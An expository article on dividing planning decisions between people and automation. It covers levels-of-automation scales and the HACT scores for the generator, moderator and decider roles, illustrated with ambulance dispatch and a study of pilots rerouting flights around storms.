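# Dividing a planning decision between people and automation: the roles of generator, moderator and decider

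## Planning with automation and the scales that describe it

In many kinds of work, people and computers now make plans together. Airlines do this to route aircraft around storms, and armed forces do it to match missiles to missions. The designer of such a system must decide which of them produces the possible plans, which starts the process and keeps it moving, and which makes the final choice. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have described this division of labour in several ways, most of which grew out of the study of supervisory control.

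In supervisory control, a computer largely runs a process while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe the person as dealing with the computer only intermittently, sending commands and receiving feedback, while the computer deals with the task itself. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), helped originate the idea that automation comes in levels. In *Automation*, he divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience.

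### Sending ambulances to a disaster

Suppose an earthquake has hit a city, and a dispatcher has twelve ambulances, five places with injured people and four hospitals. The dispatcher plans to move the worst injured first and keep one ambulance back for ordinary emergencies, programs these priorities into the dispatch software, and then monitors the vehicles on a map. If one of them stops, the dispatcher has to diagnose why and perhaps intervene by sending another. Afterwards, the ambulance service applies what it has learned by changing its settings for the next disaster.

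Even at this size, the number of possible plans is enormous. An ambulance that can go to any of five sites and then to any of four hospitals has 20 possible trips, so twelve ambulances have 20<sup>12</sup> combinations, roughly four million billion, for the first trip alone. Hard constraints, which are conditions a plan must meet, rule out many of these. For example, a patient on a ventilator needs a vehicle that can power it, and a hospital without a burns unit cannot take patients with serious burns. Soft constraints are preferences, such as keeping families together or sparing a crew that has worked all night. Violating one makes a plan worse but does not rule it out.

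People will not all agree on which of the surviving plans is best. A planning algorithm ranks plans with an objective function, a formula that gives each plan a score, and somebody has to choose that formula. For example, four patients might wait 5, 5, 5 and 25 minutes under one plan, and 12 minutes each under another. The first plan has the lower average wait (10 minutes against 12), but one patient waits more than twice as long as anyone does under the second. An algorithm will pick the first plan if it minimises the average wait and the second if it minimises the longest wait. More computation cannot determine which plan the dispatcher should prefer.

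Then an aftershock closes a bridge, and all the scores change. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, points out that when constraints keep shifting, so does what counts as optimal. It therefore often makes sense to satisfice, which means accepting a plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Under time pressure, Cummings argues, a robust plan produced quickly is often preferable to one that needs long computation and may rest on wrong assumptions. If a dispatcher spends ten minutes finding a plan that cuts the average wait by two minutes, the delay outweighs the gain.

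### Speed, brittleness and the person watching

The computer adds speed and search. It can score many assignments before the dispatcher finishes reading the first casualty report, and it will not overlook any of the ambulances. A committee of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, cites modern electric grids, where computers process far more data than a person could and adjust the system rapidly as the load changes.

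The accompanying weakness is brittleness, a planner's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not model. Cummings explains that an optimisation algorithm can take account only of the quantifiable variables its designers judged critical. One of Cummings's examples is a route planner, which will usually return the quickest route between a start and a goal, but an accident or bad weather missing from its data can make that route slow or impossible. The output may not reveal the problem, so a plan that sends ambulances over a collapsed bridge can look as finished on the screen as a sound one.

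Better sensors help only partly. The National Academies committee observes that sensors measure what they can, which is seldom the information that matters most to the person deciding. For example, a satellite fix locates an ambulance to within a few metres but does not show whether the crew can get a stretcher down the stairs.

The obvious remedy is to keep a person in the process who knows about the bridge and the stairs. That works only if the person checks the computer's suggestions carefully, and people tend to accept such suggestions without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. The more often the suggestions are right, the less reason the dispatcher has to look hard at the next one.

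The person also needs situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A chapter by Cummings, Sheridan and Mitchell divides it into the usual three levels: perceiving the important cues, understanding what they mean together, and projecting how the situation will develop. A dispatcher may see that an ambulance has stopped (the first level) without realising that the road is blocked (the second) or that the two vehicles behind it will be stuck as well (the third). Situation awareness is hard to measure. Researchers can question people during a task, but the questions may disturb the work, and people who expect them may behave differently. Researchers can also ask people to rate their own awareness, but Cummings and colleagues consider these ratings more informative about how people judge themselves than about what they know. Experimental findings on situation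 awareness therefore deserve some caution.

People's skills can also fade, some more than others. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, summarises a simulator study in which Casner and colleagues varied the automation available to 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400. The pilots had kept their ability to scan instruments and fly by hand, but their cognitive skills had declined more. They navigated worse without the flight management computer and were worse at recognising failures. When a plan goes wrong, a supervisor needs skills more like these cognitive ones than like hand-flying.

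### The ten-level scale

Early attempts to divide the work were lists. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what machines do better (speed, consistency, deductive calculation) and what people do better (judgement, inductive reasoning, coping with variation). According to Cummings, critics objected that such a list encourages engineers to look for places to replace a person with a machine. It offers little help with work that people and machines do together.

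*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the scale that came to dominate the field. The report reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and of the arms and sensors they carry. A teleoperator is a machine that a person works from a distance, and Sheridan and Verplank examined, among other questions, how the operator's control depends on the degree of automation. They arranged the possibilities in order, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Accounts differ on whether the original scale had ten levels. Cummings wrote in 2014 that the framework grew to ten levels later, but the chapter that Cummings wrote with Mitchell and Sheridan describes the 1978 scale as already running from 1 to 10. The chapter is probably more reliable on this point, because Sheridan co-wrote the original report.

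Researchers now usually cite the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below paraphrases its first six levels and quotes the last four as Gawron reproduces them. The right-hand column applies each level to the dispatcher.

| Level | What the computer does | In the ambulance control room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The dispatcher works from a wall map and a radio |
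| 2 | Lays out all the alternatives | Every possible assignment is on the screen |
| 3 | Cuts them down to a few | Three assignments are on the screen |
| 4 | Puts forward a single one | One assignment is on the screen, and the dispatcher may ignore it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once a person approves | The order goes out when the dispatcher presses a key |
| 6 | Acts by itself after a limited time for a veto | The order goes out after thirty seconds unless the dispatcher cancels it |
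| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | The order goes out and a notice follows |
| 8 | "informs the human only if asked" | The dispatcher finds out by looking up the order |
| 9 | "informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to" | The software reports some orders and not others, by its own rule |
| 10 | "decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human" | The ambulances move and the dispatcher has no part in it |

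The steps between levels are uneven. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many suggestions the person receives, but the person always makes the choice. Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the person is told after the computer has acted, and none allows a veto. This is presumably why Cummings and colleagues place human interaction with automation at levels 2 to 6. An article in SKYbrary, an aviation-safety library, similarly placed the decision aids then reaching air traffic controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5.

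At level 5, called management by consent, the automation acts only after a person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless a person vetoes in time. The person can stop any plan at either level, but the levels differ when the person does nothing. If the dispatcher is on the telephone when a suggestion arrives, the ambulance stays in its bay at level 5 but goes out at level 6. The risk is therefore delay at level 5 and a bad plan going ahead at level 6.

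How useful a veto is depends on how much time the dispatcher has to check the assignment. If the veto window lasts thirty seconds and checking takes two minutes, the dispatcher can cancel an order but cannot find out in time whether it should be cancelled. Approval can also become a formality if the dispatcher accepts every suggestion at a glance, so that a system designed for level 5 operates near level 7 in practice.

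No level of automation suits every task. Cummings and colleagues report that higher levels generally reduce workload in routine operations, but that too high a level leads to fading skills, lost situation awareness, brittleness, and trouble diagnosing a failure and taking over by hand. Too low a level leaves people overloaded when time is short, exposed to their own biases, and inconsistent from one case to the next. Oddly, they also list boredom and complacency as problems of too low a level. In a 1987 paper that Gawron describes, the aviation researcher Earl Wiener associated both with full automation, and workload and fatigue with manual control. Wiener's view seems more natural for dispatching, since a dispatcher routing twelve ambulances by radio is unlikely to be bored.

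### Four stages instead of one

A dispatch system rarely uses the same level of automation throughout. The software may track every vehicle without help while a person makes all the assignments. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level.

The first stage is acquiring information, which in the ambulance case includes vehicle positions, casualty reports and free hospital beds. The second is analysing it, for instance by predicting travel times or which hospital will fill up first. The third is selecting a decision, here which ambulances to send to which sites. The fourth is acting on it by sending the orders to the crews. A service might automate the first and last stages almost completely, use software for part of the second, and keep the third at level 4, where the computer recommends and the dispatcher chooses.

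Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing some of it. For example, when software takes over a dispatcher's tracking, the dispatcher has to monitor the software.

Describing automation by four stages is an improvement on giving a whole system one number, and for some purposes it is enough. It is harder to apply to planning, which spans the second and third stages because working out the options is partly analysis and partly decision. Cummings and colleagues place most of the supervisor's interaction with automation in those two stages.

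### What a single number leaves out

Two control rooms can both be at level 5 and still plan differently. In the first, the software works out a complete assignment and the dispatcher approves it. In the second, the dispatcher marks a bridge as closed and reserves two ambulances for the north of the city before the software fills in the rest. The dispatcher then moves one vehicle, asks for a new search, and approves the result. Both rooms get a 5 because the computer carries out a plan after a person has consented. But the second room's plan accounts for the closed bridge from the start, while the first room's does so only if the dispatcher spots the problem in a finished plan, which is the kind of checking that automation bias undermines.

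The number mostly shows who has the authority to make or stop the final choice. It also gives some information about who builds the options, since levels 2 to 4 distinguish a full set from a few and from one, but at each of those levels the computer builds the options and the person receives them. No level describes a person and a computer building a plan together, or a person reworking the computer's draft. The omission is a little surprising, because engineers working on undersea manipulators in the late 1970s already distinguished trading control, where one party hands a task to the other, from sharing it, where both work on the same task at once.

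The level number also gives almost no information about who starts the planning and sets its pace. Level 6 involves a deadline, but the scale cannot distinguish a dispatcher who asks for a new plan when one seems necessary from a dispatcher whose software requires a decision every two minutes.

Later researchers tried to improve on the earlier scales. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested a scale that included options generated jointly by people and automation. Shneiderman (2020) proposed measuring human control separately from automation, so that a system could score high on both. The human-automation collaboration taxonomy (HACT) also uses levels, but it scores a system separately on three roles: the generator, which produces the options; the moderator, which keeps the process moving; and the decider, which makes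 the final choice and holds the veto.

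## The three roles and how they are scored

Sylvain Bruni and four colleagues introduced HACT at a military command-and-control conference in 2007, and Mary Cummings and Bruni published a fuller version in 2009. They intended it for planning and resource allocation, and one of their examples was sending ambulances to a disaster. Victor Riley had already proposed a scale with two dimensions in 1989, one for the automation's authority and one for the information it works with. HACT went further by giving each part of the collaboration its own level.

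HACT's designers define collaboration fairly strictly. The parties, human or automated, must work on a problem together in a coordinated way and share an understanding of what the problem is. The scores show who does the work and who can stop it, but not whether the parties share that understanding. Two parties can divide work neatly while solving different problems. For instance, a dispatcher may be trying to shorten the longest wait while the software minimises the average wait.

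### The steps of a decision

HACT rests on a model of how people and automation reach a decision. Its designers started from the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. They kept the first and last, acquiring data and acting, and merged analysis and selection into a single decision-making process with several steps of its own. In the ambulance control room, after the aftershock has closed the bridge, the steps would run like this:

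1. Data acquisition. Satellite fixes, casualty calls and counts of free beds come in, and the system turns them into working data.
2. Analysis. The dispatcher or the software works out pieces of a solution, for example that ambulances 3, 7 and 9 can reach a collapsed school within twelve minutes.
3. First evaluation. One or both of them judge whether those pieces are any good and make sub-decisions that steer the search, such as treating the bridge as closed or holding ambulance 9 in reserve.
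4. Assembly. The pieces that survive become one or more feasible solutions, here complete assignments of all twelve vehicles.
5. Second evaluation. The dispatcher or the software compares the complete assignments.
6. Selection. One of them picks an assignment, or picks none.
7. Veto. A party with the power of veto can block the assignment.
8. Action. If nobody has blocked it, the orders go to the crews.

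The process usually returns to an earlier step at least once. Analysis may show that someone needs to request more data, such as a crew's report on whether a side road is passable. Work can return to analysis after the first evaluation, and to either of those steps after assembly. A veto has the largest effect, because it leaves no output and the whole process starts again.

The sub-decisions at step 3 are probably the most useful addition. On the ten-level scale, a decision is more or less a single event at the end, when a person accepts or rejects the computer's output. In HACT's model, the dispatcher and the software have by then made many small decisions that limit the final options. For example, a dispatcher who holds ambulance 9 in reserve rules out every assignment that uses it before seeing any of them.

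### Where one role ends and another begins

The generator covers steps 2 to 4, from analysis to the assembly of feasible solutions. Software that predicts travel times to help the dispatcher build an assignment does part of this work, even if it never proposes an assignment itself. A person and a computer can share the role in different ways. The dispatcher might set constraints for the software to search within, or the software might propose a batch of assignments for the dispatcher to narrow down.

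The decider chooses among the feasible solutions. In HACT, once one party has vetoed a plan, the other cannot override the veto. The generator and the decider never cover the same step, although one person can fill both roles.

The distinction between generating and deciding is not always clear. A dispatcher who cuts a list of ten assignments to three feasible ones is still generating, because someone still has to choose among them, but a dispatcher who cuts the list to one has in effect chosen. Separating the steps also does not make the roles independent. If the generator hands over a single assignment, the decider can only accept or reject it, whatever their formal authority.

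The moderator's role spans the whole decision-making process. The moderator starts it, prompts for sub-decisions, makes sure that each phase happens and keeps the work within any time limit. The moderator does not have to produce or choose a plan. For example, a shift manager who calls for a new plan for the north of the city within two minutes is moderating the decision, even without assigning any ambulances.

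HACT's designers see a hint of the moderator role in the step from level 4 to level 5 of the older scale, where the computer goes from suggesting an action to being ready to carry it out. But that step covers only one moment, and moderation can happen at any point from the first analysis to the veto. This breadth is a problem for HACT too, because different arrangements can get the same moderator score. Suppose the software in one control room starts a new round of planning whenever a road closes, and the dispatcher then takes as long as necessary. In another room, the dispatcher starts each round and the software ends it after a minute. A rater might reasonably give both rooms a moderator score of 0. Yet the software interrupts the first dispatcher and rushes the second, and a designer would fix these problems differently.

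### The two scales

HACT gives each role a level of collaboration, scored from 2 to −2. The moderator and generator share one scale, but the decider has a separate one because its levels describe who may choose and who may veto.

| Score | Moderator or generator | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The human fills the role alone | The human makes the final choice and the automation cannot veto it |
| 1 | Both take part, the human more | Either can make the final choice, and only the human can veto |
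| 0 | Both take part equally | Either can make the final choice, and both can veto |
| −1 | Both take part, the automation more | Either can make the final choice, and only the automation can veto |
| −2 | The automation fills the role alone | The automation makes the final choice and the human cannot veto it |

The minus sign indicates direction and is not a criticism of automation. A role is most collaborative at 0 and least collaborative at either end of its scale, where one party does everything.

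Levels 1 to 5 of the older ten-level scale all correspond to a decider score of 2, because nothing happens until a person has chosen or approved. Level 6, management by exception, corresponds to 1, and levels 7 to 10, which allow no veto, correspond to −2. The scores 0 and −1 have no counterpart on the ten-level scale, because none of its levels gives the computer a veto over the person. A dispatch tool would score −1 if either party could select an assignment but only the software could block one, for example because it would leave a district without cover.

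At 0 both parties can block, and because a veto is final, they can reach a stalemate. For example, the dispatcher might reject the software's assignment because it uses a weak bridge, and the software might reject the dispatcher's because it breaks a rule about crew hours. Each rejection restarts the process while the patients wait. The moderator has to end the cycle, perhaps by asking for the rule to change, so a designer who gives both sides a veto also needs to consider the moderator's role.

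A score of 1 is the most likely to mislead because it lies on the human side of the scale but depends on who can veto, not on who usually chooses. Management by exception scores 1 even if the software selects every assignment, and so does a system in which the dispatcher makes nearly every choice and the software steps in only when the dispatcher is busy. HACT's designers gave this score to the Patriot missile system, which fires unless its operator intervenes within seconds.

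### Three dispatch tools at the same level

A system's three scores form a three-tuple in the order moderator, generator, decider. In each of the three ambulance control room designs below, an order goes out only when the dispatcher approves it, so all three are at level 5 on the older scale.

| Design | How the dispatcher and the software work | Three-tuple | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made plan | The software starts planning whenever a report comes in, works out one complete assignment and asks the dispatcher to approve or reject it | (−2, −2, 2) | 5 |
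| Plan on request | The dispatcher starts planning at any time, marks closed roads and reserves vehicles. The software searches within those limits, and the dispatcher edits the result | (2, 0, 2) | 5 |
| Timed rounds | The dispatcher and the software build the plan as in the design above, but the software starts every round and closes it after 90 seconds. Unapproved work lapses | (−2, 0, 2) | 5 |

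Suppose again that the software has no record of the closed bridge. Even if the dispatcher spots the error in the ready-made plan, rejecting it helps little, because a rejection doesn't include a reason. The software will search the same data again and may well return another plan that uses the bridge.

Both of the other tools let the dispatcher mark the closure, but the timed version may not leave enough time. If three roads have closed and marking each takes 40 seconds, the dispatcher needs 120 seconds but has only 90. The third road stays open in the software's data, and the plan may use it.

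The level number doesn't reflect any of this, but the tuples at least show where to look. The ready-made and timed designs differ only in the generator, so any difference in results between them should come from how the options are generated. The timed and on-request designs differ only in the moderator. The natural way to use HACT in an experiment is to hold two roles constant and vary the third, as its designers did with three interfaces for assigning Tomahawk missiles.

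Three five-point scales allow 125 combinations of scores, compared with ten levels on the older scale. The extra categories are useful only if systems in different categories behave differently, which a taxonomy alone cannot establish.

### Why the scores should not be averaged

Averaging the scores in a tuple hides how the roles are divided. The averages of the three designs are about −0.67 for the ready-made plan, 1.33 for the plan on request and 0 for the timed rounds. A system that scores (0, 0, 0) also averages 0, but its people and software share all three roles. With timed rounds, they share only the building of the plan, while the software controls the pace completely and the dispatcher controls the choice completely.

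A more basic problem is that the scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank arrangements without fixing the distances between them. A generator score of 1 involves more human work than a score of 0, but the definitions don't make the step from 0 to 1 as large as the step from 1 to 2. Any set of numbers that kept the same order would work equally well.

Averages depend on those arbitrary numbers. For example, a system that scores (2, −2, −1) has an average of about −0.33, so it appears more automated than one that scores (0, 0, 0). Relabeling the top of each scale as 5 instead of 2 leaves the order unchanged, but the first system's scores become (5, −2, −1) and its average rises to about 0.67. It now appears less automated than the second, even though neither system has changed.

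Adding a decider score to a generator score also makes little sense, because a 1 on the decider scale describes a right to object, while a 1 on the generator scale describes a share of the work. A researcher can still compare performance at different scores within one role if the analysis treats the scores as ordered categories.

### Would two raters give the same score?

Raters should agree easily at the ends of the scales. For example, if the dispatcher works from a wall map and a radio, the generator score is 2. Agreement is harder in the middle, because the labels "more human" and "more automation" don't specify what a rater should count.

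HACT's designers give some guidance by example. They describe a route planner in which the operator picks every intermediate point on a mission, while the automation only checks the fuel and warns of restricted areas. Its generator score is 1. Another rater might have given it a 2 because the automation proposes nothing. The broad definition of the generator favours the 1, but it also implies that almost any computer-based tool will score below 2.

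The amount of computation is also a poor guide to the generator's score. A dispatcher may take five seconds to tell the software to keep two ambulances in the north, and the software may then score a million assignments. The software does almost all of the generator's work, but the dispatcher may have just as much influence on the plan. HACT's designers seem to favour influence, since one of their missile-planning interfaces scores 0 even though the software does most of the computing. Another, which lets the person steer the search by fewer criteria, scores −1. The wording of the scale sets no threshold between these two scores.

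Raters may also disagree about what they are scoring. The ready-made tool's manual supports a decider score of 2, but a rater who has watched the dispatcher use the tool may feel that approval has become a formality. HACT's definitions concern who has the power to choose and veto, so 2 is the correct score under them.

A proper test of the scoring's reliability would have two people score the same systems separately. Suppose they score the generator in twenty systems and agree on fourteen, or 70%. If they would have agreed on 30% by chance, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.57. Agreement on whole tuples is harder to reach. If raters agree on each role 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). When using HACT to compare systems, it helps to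 write down the scoring rules first and to report the reasons for each score along with the tuple.

### What the scores omit

HACT's designers acknowledge several omissions. The scores do not cover how the parties communicate or how long messages take, which matters if an ambulance's position on the screen is a minute old. They also do not cover transparency, meaning how well a person can see what the automation is doing and why, or distinguish detailed information from more abstract summaries. A tuple also describes the division of roles at only one point in time, so a single tuple could not describe a control room that lets the software choose routine transfers at night but requires approval for everything during a disaster.

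Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015), of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, wanted to know what affects the operators of highly automated nuclear plants. Their *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* includes the level of automation and the mental function it supports, and adds the automation's reliability, its modes of operation, the interface, the operator's training and how busy the operator is.

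Reliability matters because automation bias tends to grow as the automation improves. Two dispatch tools could both score (−2, −2, 2) even if one's software is wrong once a day and the other's is wrong once a year. The dispatcher with the better software is more likely to miss an error when one occurs.

Oxstrand and colleagues also list seven ways in which the collaboration can fail. For example, an operator may interfere with automation that is working properly or give it the wrong input. Both could easily happen with the plan-on-request tool, despite its balanced generator score, because a balanced role gives the person more chances to introduce errors as well as to correct the software.

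HACT's designers call it descriptive, not prescriptive. An analyst can use it to find a likely trouble spot in an existing system, but cannot use a tuple to predict how well a new system will perform. The designers leave open which of the three roles matters most and whether systems with a particular tuple perform consistently well or badly. They suggest that a time-critical, high-risk setting such as a nuclear plant might need full automation, (−2, −2, −2), but question whether anyone can build such a system safely when algorithms have flaws.

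*Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems* (Cummings and Bruni, 2010) compared three forms of collaboration in a mission-planning task and found that none was clearly best across a number of measures. It concluded that the choice depends on weighing costs and benefits, including the operator's workload and mission performance. In 2014 Cummings still thought that the field had made little progress in balancing roles between people and computers, more than sixty years after researchers had recognised the problem.

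### Starting from interdependence

Some researchers think the problem is dividing up the work at all. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) observe that designers of human-robot systems usually break a task into parts and allocate each part to a person or a machine. They treat supervisory control as the best-known example. But whether a person or a machine is better suited to a task changes with the situation. Designers have responded with systems that shift tasks back and forth during operation, but then someone has to work out what to shift and when, and the effects on everything else are hard to predict.

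Their deeper objection comes from organisation theory. James March and Herbert Simon pointed out that if one takes the problem of assigning tasks literally, problems of coordination disappear from view, because a list of jobs doesn't show how one job depends on another. Johnson and colleagues argue that this dependence is central to collaboration, so a designer who starts by allocating tasks leaves out the most important part.

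They propose to start from what each party lacks. By capacity they mean everything an entity needs to do an activity competently by itself, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. An entity that lacks some of this is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. A dependency is hard if the activity cannot go ahead unless someone meets it, and soft if meeting it makes the activity go better. If no sensor covers the bridge, the software has a hard dependency on somebody's report, because it cannot produce a workable plan without one. A crew that mentions thick smoke on a road that is still passable is helping with a soft dependency.

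Meeting one dependency can create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog helps the person navigate, but the person then needs a way to direct the dog. Similarly, once software does the searching in the control room, the dispatcher needs a way to specify what matters and a way to find out what assumptions the software is using.

In the resulting method, coactive design, designers aim to support three properties. Observability means each party can find out the relevant facts about what the other is doing. Predictability means each can anticipate the other well enough to plan around it, and directability means each can influence what the other does. For example, one version of the plan-on-request tool could list the road closures behind each plan, while another shows only the plan. With the second version, a dispatcher who has just taken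 over the shift cannot tell whether a colleague marked the bridge. Both versions score (2, 0, 2), but the second is much more likely to send an ambulance the wrong way.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate coactive design with their results from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries competed in three tasks with simulated robots. The competition was a demanding test of whole systems, but the effect of the design method can't be separated from that of a team's programming skill or control software. The case for coactive design therefore depends more on the reasoning behind it than on the competition results.

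The argument exposes a gap in HACT. A score of 0 means that both parties contribute, but it doesn't record what each needs from the other, which someone building the interface has to know. HACT still goes further than a simple allocation of tasks, because it can score work as shared and its process model includes loops between steps.

A defender of the role split can reply that a classification does not have to be a design method. Sheridan's book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers a similar criticism of the original levels of automation, explaining that they were never meant as design guidance in the 1978 report. HACT's designers also say openly that it is descriptive, but they hoped it would help designers improve their systems. The reply is therefore fair but does not fully answer the objection.

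Experiments provide a better defense of the framework. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), considerable research shows that human performance can depend on which aspect of a task is automated. Oxstrand and colleagues likewise report that more automation improves system performance for many mental functions but worsens it for some, including decision-making. If it matters which part of the work the computer does, a framework that separates the parts makes a real distinction, even if it misses the links between them.

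The role split is also useful for questions about authority. If an ambulance goes to the wrong hospital, an investigator can use the decider score to see quickly who could have stopped it. Coactive design can also cover authority, since Johnson and colleagues include structures that permit or forbid actions among the relationships between the parties. But a map of those relationships is long and specific to one system, so it is more useful for building a control room than for comparing several.

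The two approaches can work together. An analyst could score the tool first and see that the dispatcher and the software share the generator's role. The analyst could then list what each needs from the other at each step from analysis to assembly. The tuple narrows the search for these dependencies, and the resulting list shows the designer what to build.

### Frameworks from 2025 and 2026

Recent frameworks divide the work differently from HACT, and the differences in vocabulary could easily cause confusion. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) separates a decision-maker from a contributor, and either can be a person or an AI system. The contributor's part ranges from giving approval, through holding a veto and observing the decision, to having the option to request it. The scale can therefore describe an AI system that has to approve a person's decision, or a person who has to approve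 an AI system's decision.

This symmetry resembles HACT's decider scale, but the role labels differ. Under management by consent, the dispatcher is the decider in HACT, with a score of 2, because the dispatcher has the final say. In the Task Tensor, the software can be the decision-maker and the dispatcher a contributor who gives approval. Two engineers who agree on every detail of how a tool works could therefore name different deciders if they use different frameworks.

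Palanque's *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming* (November 2025) addresses two of HACT's weak points, one of which is change over time. It uses a framework that separates authority from control transition, which is how a party takes over, hands over or shares control. For example, the dispatch software might give up control when its data link fails, without having any authority over who takes charge next. A HACT tuple describes the arrangement before or after such a handover but not the handover itself.

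The other weak point is that HACT's scales run only from human to automation, while a real control room may have a dispatcher, a medical adviser and several software tools. If the adviser picks the hospitals and the dispatcher picks the vehicles, the generator score is 2 whether they cooperate well or badly. Palanque draws on research into groupware, software that helps groups work together, which sorts cooperative activity into production, coordination and communication. Production is close to the generator's work and coordination to the moderator's. HACT has no role for communication, which its designers admit they left out. Palanque's position paper suggests what a fuller description might contain, but it includes no experiment to test whether the extra detail improves a design.

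In September 2026 a Dutch group did show its ideas to a few potential users. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) adapted an eight-level NASA scale that covers four steps of a decision: observe, orient, decide and act. The group built two interfaces for supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats. At level 4, the automation proposes tasks and a person selects among them. At level 6, the automation acts on goals and the person can intervene afterwards. Two naval experts worked through a scenario of rising urgency and preferred neither level throughout. The group then designed a mixed version, with more automation for gathering and interpreting information than for deciding, and showed it to two more experts. Across the evaluations, the experts favoured different levels at different steps. Four opinions cannot establish how well crews would perform, but they are consistent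 with HACT's premise that one number is not enough to describe a system's automation.

The decider scale can separate conditions that a design groups under one name. The Dutch design, for example, has a mode for safety-critical actions called human-approved execution, in which the system acts after a person explicitly approves or when a visible countdown runs out. The first condition is management by consent, with a decider score of 2, and the second is management by exception, with a score of 1.

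## Rerouting aircraft and planning moonwalks: who draws the first route

More than a decade before HACT, a group centred on Ohio State University tested what happens when a computer takes on more of the generator's role while a person remains the decider. They gave airline pilots three versions of a computer tool for changing a flight's route in the air. Each version did more than the last to produce the routes, but the pilot always made the final choice. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) published the experiment in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning*. A longer report for NASA by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, sets out the results case by case.

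The group wanted to test the usual answer to brittleness, which is to leave the final decision to an expert. Whether this works may depend on what the expert has seen and done before deciding.

### The Flight Planning Testbed

An airliner often deviates from its flight plan because of storms, headwinds, congestion, a sick passenger or a closed runway. The crew must then find a new route, usually with help from the airline's dispatcher and air traffic control. Routes follow fixed airways (jet routes) between named navigation points (waypoints).

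The group's software, the Flight Planning Testbed, let a pilot compare up to four routes on a map of the continental United States. The pilot could add current or forecast radar, clouds, fronts and winds to the map. A second screen listed the arrival time, remaining fuel and turbulence for each route. In every version, the computer worked out the altitudes and speeds that would burn the least fuel.

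In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on a series of waypoints. The on-request version added a search tool. The pilot set limits on turbulence and precipitation, and the computer returned the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both tools, and the computer also displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. This suggestion allowed no turbulence or precipitation and kept the same destination.

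The experimenters did not score their designs in this way, so the three-tuples below are a later interpretation using HACT's definitions.

| Version | Where the first new route comes from | Three-tuple |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | The pilot draws it leg by leg, and the computer fills in altitudes, times and fuel | (2, 1, 2) |
| On request | The pilot sets limits and asks the computer for a route, or draws one | (2, 0, 2) |
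| Automatic | The computer proposes a route unasked, and the pilot can then search or draw | (1, −1, 2) |

The automatic version gets a moderator score of 1 because the computer started the planning, but the pilot then set the pace and decided when to stop. Its generator score is more debatable. A pilot who ignored the suggestion and drew a different route would be working much as in the sketching version, so another rater could defend a 0. The automatic and on-request versions differ in two roles on these scores, so a difference in their results could come from either role.

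The ten-level scale doesn't fit these designs well. Marquez and Cummings (2008), in *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, later placed the on-request version at level 4 and the automatic version at level 5. But level 5 is a poor match because the Testbed never carried out a plan, even an approved one. The two versions differed in whether the pilot had to ask for a route.

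Thirty commercial pilots from eight major airlines took part, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version. Each pilot trained on the software for about 90 minutes, then worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

### What the pilots chose

The table gives the number of pilots out of the ten in each group. "Both directions" means the pilot worked out routes in detail on more than one side of the weather.

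| Case | Outcome | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explored both directions | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Explored both directions | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Chose the less efficient southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Explored both directions | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Explored both directions | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | Chose the computer's northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

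In Case 1, a solid line of thunderstorms lay across the path of a flight from Portland, Oregon, to the Chicago area. Only two of the sketchers chose the northern detour that the computer suggested in the other versions, while six chose a wider one, farther from the storms.

The difference seems to have arisen at one waypoint, Dupree, South Dakota, where sketchers had to decide whether to turn towards Sioux Falls or stay north by way of Redwood Falls, Minnesota. To choose, they had to look closely at the map, where the leg to Sioux Falls ran near the storm's forecast position. Sketchers who noticed this asked what would happen if the storm moved farther north or east than forecast, and took the wider detour.

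Most pilots in the other groups looked at the computer's complete route on the national map and judged it fine. Half of the automatic group never displayed the jet routes at all, and one pilot in that group concluded there was no better way to plan the flight. Smith and colleagues considered both northern detours reasonable, so the wider one was not better. But the sketchers had thought about a risk that most of the others had not mentioned. Sketching also had a drawback, since two of the sketchers left the original route later than they should have and so burned more fuel.

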